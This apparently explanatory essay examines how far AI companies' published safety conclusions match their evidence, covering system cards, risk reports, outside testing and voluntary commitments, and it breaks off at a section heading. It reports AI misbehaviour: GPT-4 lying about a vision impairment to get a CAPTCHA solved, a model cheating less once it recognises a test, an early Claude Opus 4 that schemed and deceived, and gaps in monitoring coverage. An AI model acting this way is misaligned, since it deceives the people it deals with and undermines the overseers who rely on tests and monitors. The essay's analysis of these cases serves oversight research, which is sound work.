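# Do AI companies' published safety conclusions match the evidence they hold?

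## What the public sees and what the company holds

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, publish documents about how dangerous those models are. The most common is the system card (some companies say "model card"), a report that companies release with a new model, with test results and a conclusion about safety. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also publishes risk reports, longer documents that use evidence to argue how large a given risk from its models is. Most readers see only the company's stated conclusion, a single sentence saying that a risk is "low" or that a model has not crossed some threshold. The underlying evidence consists of raw results, transcripts of the model at work, staff surveys, internal analyses and usage data, and most of it stays inside the company.

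Governments, customers, insurers and researchers have to judge a company's safety conclusions without seeing much of the evidence behind them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observed that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether its result holds outside the test, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings.

### From a test result to a published sentence

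The record of one conclusion is unusually full because Anthropic later corrected it. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gave a rating of "very low but not negligible" to the risk that individuals or small groups with limited resources would use the company's models to obtain already known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. A system card covers one model at its release, mostly describing what that model can do. The risk report, which Anthropic expects to issue every three to six months, covers all the company's models, including those it runs only internally, and the safeguards around them.

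The evidence begins with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something harmful. One example is the virology trial in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. It was an "uplift" trial, which measures how much better people do at a task with the model's help than without it. The February report mainly covered Claude Opus 4.6, and the evaluations found high levels of biological and chemical knowledge. The "very low" rating rested on the safeguards because that finding could not support it. The safeguards were classifiers (automated filters that block dangerous exchanges), monitoring, vetting of exempted users, and bounties for outsiders who find ways past the filters.

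Companies compare such evidence with a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which stronger safeguards are due. A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, dated September 3, concludes that the model meets this threshold.

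A company can also change a safety threshold without any change in the evidence. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons once covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company wrote in its August 2026 risk report that its models may give the relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The same models might well have met the old threshold.

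Anthropic issues these reports under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework. Under the version in force from July 2026, internal experts assess the risk and draft the report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to do so as well. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, receive the draft and the comments and decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance, receive the report after that decision.

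Choosing a risk rating takes judgment, and more than one rating can be defensible. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of harm from misaligned models (models that act in ways a reasonable person would find unethical or clearly objectionable) from "very low" to "low". It wrote at the time that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating, and The Next Web reported that senior people inside the company had argued on both sides.

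Anthropic gives the final report without redactions to at least 200 employees, a version with few redactions to other regular staff, and one with more redactions to the public. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to give a brief reason for it. The February report's table of contents lists one appendix only as "Appendix redacted". Even the complete report is only part of what the company holds. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a US nonprofit that tests advanced models and reviews companies' risk reports) drew on five passages missing from the public text, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

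Later documents then repeat conclusions without the evidence for them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 repeats the "low rather than very low" rating and refers the reader to the August report for the reasons.

In August 2026 Anthropic revised its February conclusion on biological weapons. The Next Web reported that the company's classifiers had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models to produce training data. About 50,000 people, vetted only by outside vendors, generated roughly 133 million exchanges there in that time. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so nothing reached a reviewer. Anthropic later used another of its models to check every human message from the period. Staff read the 62 flagged transcripts that remained after excluding those from its own teams and from deliberate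 attempts to break the safeguards, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Even so, the company retroactively changed its February rating from "very low" to "low", and wrote that other unknown gaps now seemed more likely.

### Is it accurate, does it follow, is it true?

People who argue about safety reports often confuse three questions: whether the company reported its evidence accurately, whether that evidence supports the conclusion, and whether the conclusion is true. A company can report all its results accurately but reason badly from them, and it can be right that the risk was low even if it hid half its results.

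Nothing suggests that Anthropic misreported its evidence in February. But the support for its conclusion was weaker than it looked, because the argument relied on the classifiers and the company later said it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". By Anthropic's own later assessment, the conclusion was false, though only by one step on the scale, so the report's apparent honesty was not proof that its rating was correct.

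Accuracy is the easiest of the three to check, at least for someone with access to the files. But a company with a large volume of records may not know everything in them, and it can report only the evidence it has looked at. In 2026 Anthropic searched its records for tests in which a model had reached the real internet. The automated search missed a batch of transcripts, and staff found a fourth incident, from January, only while gathering material for METR. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts.

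Experts can argue over whether the evidence supports a conclusion, and outside reviewers treat this question separately. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judges the adequacy of the information under one heading and the rigour of the analysis under another. Whether the conclusion is true is much harder to establish, because the harms are rare and catastrophic, and a year without one is compatible with a wide range of risks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August document, that there seems to be no strict definition separating "very low" from "low" or "medium". Without one, even a reader who held all the evidence could not say exactly what would prove the rating wrong.

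### How conclusion and evidence come apart

A company's stated conclusion can fail to match its evidence in four main ways. The company may leave out results, draw a conclusion that the results only weakly support, use tests too weak to detect the danger, or state its conclusion more firmly in public than in private.

AI companies have omitted test results from ordinary product announcements. Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), noted that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for a rival model shortly before, and wondered whether GPT-4o did worse on the other four. Omissions are harder to notice in a safety report because there is no standard list of tests to compare it with. In an unusual check in August 2026, Anthropic gave an instance of its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents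 and code, and asked it whether the draft risk report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The model's review called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful, but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports", because a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. It also objected that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment. The Next Web reported that Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them alongside the text. Because the reviewer was Anthropic's own model and took 24 minutes, its objections are better evidence than its approval, which counts for little.

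The standard case of a disputed inference is OpenAI's study of whether GPT-4 helps people plan a biological attack. The researchers split the work into five parts, from devising a threat to releasing it, and tested students and experts with and without the model. Students with the model did better on three parts, and experts with it did better on all five. OpenAI then applied a statistical correction meant for testing several unrelated hypotheses, where each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. The correction made the threshold for significance five times stricter, and by that standard OpenAI reported no statistically significant effect. Chan objected that the five parts belong to one task, and that the combined improvement is significant for people with some expertise. Correcting for multiple tests is normal practice, and OpenAI may have chosen it in good faith, but it made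 a worrying result look reassuring. Outsiders could dispute the choice only because they knew how OpenAI had done the analysis.

Weak tests are a harder problem to fix, because they may mislead the company as well as its readers. Much depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. Chan found that GPT-4o scored 87.2% on a broad academic test when OpenAI questioned it in the same way as the other models, and 88.7% when it was prompted to reason step by step. A company selling a model has an incentive to look for the higher score on a test like this, but not on a danger test, where a low score lets the release go ahead. Anthropic (2026) still has a 2024 admission on its policy page that some of its evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. An internal report had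 recorded the shortcoming, and the company thought it unlikely that the tests had understated the model's abilities by much.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In an experiment that thezvi quotes from the August report, Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat habitually on graded tasks, then gave it impossible coding problems. When the instructions presented the exercise as a test for cheating, the model cheated significantly less, and in its written reasoning it often explained that honesty would pass this test. An earlier version without the special training showed no significant change. Because Anthropic deliberately trained this model to cheat, the result doesn't show how common such behaviour is in released models, but a clean score is weaker evidence than it seems when the model can recognise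 the test.

Tests can also become less informative as models improve. In the August report, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic said it was less confident than before about an unreleased model because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's reading of the document, also lists a category of internal traffic of which the company's monitor samples 0.2%. If the sampling is random, the monitor would have about an 18% chance of sampling at least one of a hundred separate bad events in that traffic.

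A company's published wording can also leave out doubts expressed in private. A team may conclude privately that a model is "probably below the threshold, though two of us disagree", and the company may publish "below the threshold" without changing any numbers. The public and private versions of a 2026 conclusion about a "factor of 2" differed in this way. Redaction can also remove doubts, though readers can see that something is missing. Anthropic's August report lists ten controls that protect its models from theft, and rud.is noticed that the company had redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Readers therefore know that most of the controls have caveats, but cannot discount any particular one.

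### Reasons for withholding evidence

There are good reasons for much of this secrecy. A full account of a biological test would include the answers that made the model dangerous. In its April 2026 risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic's stated grounds for redaction were that a passage would raise the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify the loss. The company's policy also lists legal duties, such as export controls and contracts with third parties, and the privacy of individuals as grounds.

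One security reason for withholding information is specific to AI. According to rud.is, Anthropic described certain weaknesses in its internal monitoring only in the unredacted August report, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. If the public version included them, a future model trained on it could learn where monitoring is weak.

Competition is another reason to withhold information. Disclosure can expose trade secrets, as in any business, but in AI it may also bring dangerous systems closer. According to thezvi, a leading company speeds up its competitors because they train their own models on its models' output (distillation), its research spreads, and its successes attract investment. To hinder distillation, Anthropic gives users only a shortened paraphrase of some of the text its newest public model writes between steps of a task. Outside researchers would like to read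 the original text to understand what the model is doing.

Outsiders cannot tell whether a redaction is necessary or merely convenient for the company. Anthropic commits to an external review when a report is "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with it. The commitment applies only if the report also covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research, and the company's own officers, board or trust decide whether the redactions are significant. Employees who have read the full version can object. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential, but point out that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors and security testers under controlled terms. Evidence that must be kept from the public can therefore still be shown to some outsiders.

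### What a statement of low risk is worth

The following calculation helps show how much a reader should change their estimate of a risk when a company calls it "low". The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real company.

Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. Suppose also that the company would say "low" in 99% of the cases where the risk is low, and in 80% of the cases where it is high. Out of 1,000 imagined cases:

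| | Company says "low" | Company says "high" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Risk is low | 891 | 9 | 900 |
| Total | 971 | 29 | 1,000 |

The company says "low" 971 times, and in 80 of those the risk is high. An assurance of "low" therefore lowers the reader's estimate of the chance that the risk is high from 10% to 80/971, or about 8.2%. The estimate barely changes because the company would give the assurance almost as often if the risk were high. If a reviewer stops half of the false assurances, 40 of the remaining 931 assurances are false, and the figure falls to about 4.3%. For it to fall to 1%, false assurances could get through in only 9 of the 100 high-risk cases.

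The 80% includes every high-risk case in which the tests were too weak, the model recognised them as tests, or a filter was off and nobody knew, so a case can count towards it without anyone having lied. A reviewer who reads only the company's file can catch a suppressed result or a bad inference, but would probably have missed the gap on the feedback platforms because it was not in the file.

If this company says "high", the reader's estimate rises from 10% to 20/29, or about 69% (right-hand column). An admission against the speaker's interest is far more informative than a reassurance. This is a reason to give weight to Anthropic's upward revisions of August 2026, even where its earlier "very low" deserved little weight.

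A company's safety conclusion is more credible when the company would face consequences for publishing a false one. If it would face none for falsely reporting "low" risk, the rating gives readers almost no information, even if the company sincerely believes it. The consequences are greater when 200 employees have read the full version and are free to speak, when a reviewer can publish a disagreement, or when a regulator can impose a fine.

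## The first outside tests and the promises to publish, 2019 to 2024

The system card began as a much shorter document about a different kind of harm. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of whom worked at Google, proposed that developers release each trained model with a one- to two-page "model card". They presented the idea at a conference in January 2019. Researchers had recently found that commercial face-recognition systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, but only after companies had put the systems into use. A card would describe what a model was for, how the developer had tested it, and how well it worked for people of different ages, sexes and skin types. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that buyers would use the cards to compare models and that policymakers would use them to learn how a model could fail. But the developer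 writes the card, and the proposal did not require companies to reveal proprietary training techniques.

OpenAI adapted the format for GPT-4 in March 2023. The system card appended to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits the earlier idea and covers the whole product, including usage rules, access controls and monitoring for abuse. Some of the card's conclusions are much harder to check than a face detector's error rate, which anyone with the detector and a set of labelled photographs can measure again. Few people outside OpenAI could repeat the experiments behind the statement that GPT-4 probably cannot copy itself and gather resources on its own.

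In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) had already argued that other people should be able to check what developers say about their systems. The paper grew out of an April 2019 workshop and had dozens of authors from companies, universities and think tanks. AI companies were publishing ethics principles at the time, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether the companies followed them. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that passengers trust aircraft because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that keep flying safe, rather than the manufacturers' publicity. They wanted AI developers to make verifiable claims, which they defined as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear". "Our model failed these twelve tasks under these conditions" meets this definition, but "our model is safe" is too vague.

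Brundage and colleagues' ten recommendations included work on third-party auditing, in which an independent auditor sees confidential material and judges whether a company's claims are accurate. According to *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021), such an auditor can either vouch for a claim or release the restricted information in anonymous or aggregated form. But nobody had established techniques for auditing AI systems or settled who would pay, so Brundage and colleagues recommended only a task force to research the options. They regarded private audits as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute.

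### GPT-4 and Claude, March 2023

Elizabeth Barnes, who co-wrote the paper at OpenAI, later led the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. The team became METR in December 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, it asked ARC to assess whether the model could replicate itself and acquire resources without human help.

ARC connected the model to a simple program that carried out its commands, so it could run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The researchers wanted to know whether this system, running on a rented server with a small amount of money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down. In one test, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

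OpenAI gave ARC several early versions of GPT-4, but not the version it released. ARC also could not fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. ARC found the versions it tested "ineffective" at replicating themselves. At the front of the system card, OpenAI summarised this as a finding that "the current model" was probably not yet capable of doing so. In the detailed section, OpenAI was more cautious and wrote that ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning "before a reliable judgement" of the released model was possible. It also acknowledged that the final version could handle longer texts and solve problems better, and that weaknesses in these areas had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests on the launch version on March 10, four days before release,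 which left hardly any time for outsiders to repeat their work on it.

The evaluators later published a fuller account that also covered Anthropic's Claude. For *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four agents, each combining a language model with a program (the "scaffolding") that lets it act on a computer. They gave the agents twelve tasks, all of which they thought were easier than surviving independently in the real world. The easiest was to find a password in a set of files. One of the hardest was to steal a student's university login with a phishing email; the student had consented, and the researchers intercepted the messages. When a model refused a task, a human replaced the refusal with a sentence of agreement and let it continue, because the researchers wanted to measure ability, not willingness.

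In the phishing test, an agent built on the released GPT-4 took more than a hundred actions. It researched the wrong person, made an unconvincing copy of a Harvard login page, and got stuck in a loop while signing up for web hosting. Between them, the agents completed four of the twelve tasks: finding the password, making a phone call, listing the day's top BBC articles, and looking up a figure on Wikipedia. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate and adapt on their own. But they warned that the tests "do not upper-bound the risk from a particular model", because fine-tuning, better scaffolding, or custom tools might produce a more capable agent from the same model.

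They also found that the released GPT-4 completed a few tasks that the early version had not, so ARC's original tests had somewhat understated its abilities. The released model was still far from replicating itself, which means OpenAI's conclusion was probably right, but the evidence from testing that model became public only months after the release.

Outsiders often described this work as an audit. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, posted in May 2024, METR rejected that description and called the tests "informal pilots of what an audit might involve", or research collaborations. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and wrote that "we didn't have any right or responsibility to disclose our findings" outside the companies. There was no formal expectation that the results would influence the decision to release, and METR lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. In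 a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, OpenAI had listed self-replication among the dangers for which outsiders tested GPT-4 before release, in a sentence that did not mention that the testers never had the released model.

### Tests of GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

METR published reports on three more models in 2024: GPT-4o on August 7, o1-preview on September 12 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet on October 30. The o1-preview report came out the same day OpenAI released the model. The other two came out about three months after GPT-4o's release in May and about four months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's release in June.

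OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives the company's own results on similar tasks. GPT-4o never completed a full replication task in 100 trials, though it managed some of the steps, and it failed all ten trials on a selection of METR's machine-learning tasks. Ten trials is a small sample, since a model that succeeds one time in ten would still fail ten independent trials about 35% of the time. The card also reports a score of 95% on OpenAI's research coding interview, but the model had 100 attempts at each problem and needed only one success.

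METR found that neither o1-preview nor the smaller o1-mini exceeded the best public model it had already tested, but added that "we could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) compared METR's work on an o1 model with METR's own example of a testing protocol, and found that the resources for testing before release fell well below it. METR expected its results to be underestimates, because the agents had limited computing time and the staff had little time to improve the scaffolding. When OpenAI released the full o1 in December 2024, METR had again tested an earlier version. Companies have long since replaced all these models, so the scores are only of historical interest. In both years, the testers had the wrong version and too little time, and could not establish the most that a model could do.

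### Why testers wanted more than the model's answers

Most of this testing was "black-box", meaning testers could send the model inputs and read its outputs but could not examine or change the model itself. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more access. With "white-box" access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, auditors can search much more efficiently for inputs that defeat its safeguards. They can also study how the model arrives at an answer, and fine-tune it to see whether it is able to do what it refuses to do. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see information about the model's development, such as training data, documentation and the company's internal test results.

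In the GPT-4 tests, the evaluators overwrote the model's refusals. This let them see what it did once it stopped refusing, but not what it could have done after further training on the task.

Giving auditors access to a model's weights is risky because anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. It is less risky than stronger access, and the outputs show how the system would behave in use. The paper leaves open when auditors need more. For dangerous capabilities, I think that depends on the test result. If a model completes a dangerous task, its outputs prove it has the ability, but if it fails, the cause may be weak elicitation, and stronger access helps auditors find out.

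### What the companies promised

During these tests, governments asked companies to promise outside testing and public reports. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, accepted the eight voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen organisations from several countries accepted the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The wording on reports and outsiders was as follows ("red-teaming" means attacking a system to find its flaws).

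| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", including safety evaluations | "Provide public transparency on the implementation" of the safety commitments |
| Exceptions | Dangerous-capability tests included only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose" | Where openness would "increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" out of proportion to the benefit to society |
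| Outside involvement | "internal and external red-teaming", "drawing on independent domain experts" | Consider outside evaluations "as appropriate"; explain "how, if at all" outsiders are involved |

The White House text set no deadline for a report, which mattered in 2025, when some companies published theirs well after release. It also did not define which releases were "significant", or say how much access outside testers would get and whether they could publish what they found. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

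The July commitments on particular models also applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that this excluded any new model that was merely as capable as GPT-4. The September version changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model, so a company behind the leaders would also have to report on its next advance. Both versions required reports only for public releases, so a company could use a powerful model internally without publishing anything about it. In January 2025, METR, which had run several of the early tests, argued in its *Updates* that models can be dangerous before public deployment, so testing them just before release is not an adequate way to manage the risk.

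The Seoul commitments went further on what companies should do about danger. Each company would define thresholds at which a risk became intolerable and publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below the thresholds. But the companies set their own thresholds, with input from governments only "as appropriate", and the commitments did not specify who would decide whether a model had crossed one. Companies also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved, so a company could keep that promise by explaining that no outsiders took part.

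Few of the people involved thought that promises would be enough in the long run. The White House called its commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who led a report on AI safety for the Seoul summit, welcomed the new promises but said in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". In the meantime, governments relied on the companies' own reports and on tests by outsiders the companies had invited. This could work only if the companies published enough for others to judge whether they had kept their promises.

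Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to judge this from what sixteen companies had published by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a point wherever a company's own documents showed it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. A low score does not prove a company broke its promises, because only the commitment on public reporting required it to publish evidence. The White House had set up no way to monitor the rest, so outsiders often could not tell whether a company had broken a promise or kept it without saying so.

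## Late safety reports and short outside tests, 2025 and 2026

The White House commitments set no deadline for publishing safety reports. Between February and July 2025, OpenAI, Google and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) released four prominent systems without a safety report. Three of the reports appeared weeks later, and OpenAI decided not to publish the fourth.

| System | Released | Safety report | Gap | Company's explanation |
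|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | February 2, 2025 | February 25, 2025 | 23 days | None at launch; the card came when OpenAI opened the tool to more subscribers |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 days | The model was "experimental", then a "preview" |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | None planned | – | "Not a frontier model" |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 42 days | None at launch; an adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |

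Gemini 2.5 Pro drew the most criticism, because Google had promoted it as its most capable model yet. It launched on March 25, according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025), an evaluation by the security company Promptfoo. On April 2 Google told Fortune magazine that it had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". A week later Nolan and Kahn reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025) that no documentation had appeared. On April 16 Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in which it promised a detailed technical report once the whole 2.5 series was generally available.

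According to Dataconomy, a technology news site, Google published technical reports only for models that had left the "experimental" stage. Thomas Woodside, who works on AI safety policy, pointed out that Google's last report on dangerous-capability tests dated from June 2024 and covered a model announced that February. The "preview" label did little to limit who could use Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kahn and Nolan (2025) noted in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that people could already use it through Google's AI Studio, with some limits, and that Google was offering it widely to American college students. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* page gives June 17 as the date of general availability. A longer report came out later that month, about three months after the public first got access to the model.

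Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, saw two possible reasons why the April card lacked important test results. Google might not have finished testing, in which case it had released the model without knowing how dangerous it was, or it might have been holding the results back until the full release. Google said it had tested the model before release, which favoured the second explanation, but outsiders could not check that claim.

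In August 2025, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name all government agencies and outside testers involved, with the dates of their tests. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested Gemini 2.5. In April it had not answered when Fortune asked whether the institute had tested the model. Google had promised at Seoul to explain how outsiders were involved, and it gave this one-sentence answer five months after the model's launch.

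Google said it was "inaccurate" to claim that it had reneged on its promises. Its denial was defensible on the wording of the commitments, since neither the White House nor the Seoul text set a deadline. But Google's reading let it postpone the detailed report for as long as it called the model a preview, even though people could already try to misuse the model. The lawmakers' definition of deployment would have ruled out that delay.

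OpenAI gave a different reason for not reporting on GPT-4.1. It did not regard GPT-4.1 as a frontier model, because its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks. The safety argument is that if a more capable model is safe, a less capable one should be too. That holds only if the stronger model is stronger at every dangerous task and the weaker one has safeguards at least as good. Scores on "many benchmarks" do not establish either condition. Readers also could not consult the safety report for o3 and o4-mini when GPT-4.1 came out, because OpenAI released those models and their report two days later. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which it had placed below its danger thresholds. As Kahn and Nolan observed, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the improvement had pushed GPT-4.1 past one of those thresholds.

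Google made a similar argument in August 2026, but published it in a model card. For Gemini 3.5 Audio, a group of speech models, Google DeepMind (2026) based its safety conclusion on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, its most generally capable models at the time. Neither had reached the company's danger thresholds. Readers at least know which models Google tested, and can ask whether a speech model poses dangers that the tested models don't, such as imitating a person's voice.

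xAI took the longest of the three companies that eventually published. Its documentation was still weak a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a nonprofit had seven outside experts grade nine companies. In July 2026 xAI received a D- for risk assessment, against C+ for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The index criticises xAI for providing no data on whether its models can automate AI research, and for having no procedure that connects a crossed threshold to a decision about release. xAI was not among the five companies that answered the institute's survey, so part of the low grade may reflect what it did not disclose rather than what it did not do.

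Long delays seem to have become rarer in 2026, perhaps because California has since January required companies to publish a report by the time they deploy a new frontier model. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had published a system card with the model and rated its cybersecurity abilities "High". The group alleged that OpenAI's safety framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level, and that the company had released the model without them. It could make this argument only because OpenAI had published both the rating and the framework. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied.

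Google's Gemini 3.5 models did not repeat the 2025 case. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) under May 19. The larger Gemini 3.5 Pro had no card that summer because Google had not released it. The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models* cited a Bloomberg report that the model was months behind schedule.

### Longer reports

Safety reports have also grown. In November 2025 Google published a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, manipulation and, in an exploratory way, misalignment. thezvi complained that Google still did not name its outside testers, so nobody could ask them to confirm Google's account. By September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model,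 was more than 200 pages long.

Page counts are a poor guide to how well a company has supported its safety conclusion. About 40 pages of Anthropic's card cover general abilities such as coding and office work, and another 27 cover the model's welfare. The evaluations for chemical and biological weapons take about 16. In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the corresponding part takes about 11 pages and also covers radiological and nuclear weapons. METR's findings, the main independent evidence in Anthropic's card on whether the model could automate AI research, take less than three pages.

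Long documents are also harder to keep consistent. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic rated the alignment risk "low" in the executive summary and "very low" in the body. It corrected the summary to "very low" on June 25, 2026, more than two weeks after release. Someone who read only the original summary would have thought Anthropic rated the risk "low" two months before it raised its rating to that level.

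In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) found little in the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 on whether the model behaved better or worse when it recognised a test, or by how much. Anthropic had used tools that read the model's internal states to look for signs of such recognition. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audit, these signs were connected to a concrete choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Without knowing the direction and size of the effect, readers cannot tell how far to discount the audit's results.

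A short report could be more useful than either company's if it stated which version of the model the company tested, how many attempts the model had, how hard testers tried to get its best performance, and what result would have stopped the release. It would also name the outside testers and say how long they had access, which in 2025 was often only a short time.

### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for safety, compared with months in the past. Some testers had less than a week with o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of the model's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

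OpenAI's reply is reasonable for tests that already exist, since a company can run an automated test on a new model overnight. Automation helps less with abilities that nobody has written a test for, and the GPT-4 tester's account suggests that people needed time to find those.

METR published its evaluation of o3 and o4-mini on April 16, 2025, the day OpenAI released them. It described the testing period as relatively short. It used only simple scaffolding and expected that more effort would produce higher scores. METR's reports were arriving sooner than most had in 2024.

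OpenAI also controlled what METR could publish. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5. It estimated that the model could complete half of the software tasks that take a person about 162 minutes, but the plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes was too wide to support a firm conclusion on its own. METR also relied on there being no important changes to the model's design and training, which outsiders can learn about only from the company.

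Testers often receive an unfinished version of a model, as ARC had with GPT-4, so their results may not show how the released model will behave. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, a 2026 commentary on the website LessWrong, reports a substantial gap between the abilities of the early Claude Mythos Preview that the UK AI Security Institute first tested and those of the final version. An early version can also look worse than the released model. In 2025 Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic trained the model further before releasing it.

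Testers also learn more if they can read the model's written reasoning and switch off its safeguards. The reasoning can show whether the model failed because it lacked the ability, misread the instructions or suspected it was being tested. With the safeguards on, the model may fail a task only because it refuses to do it. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 card says that outside evaluators receive versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both.

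### Ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1

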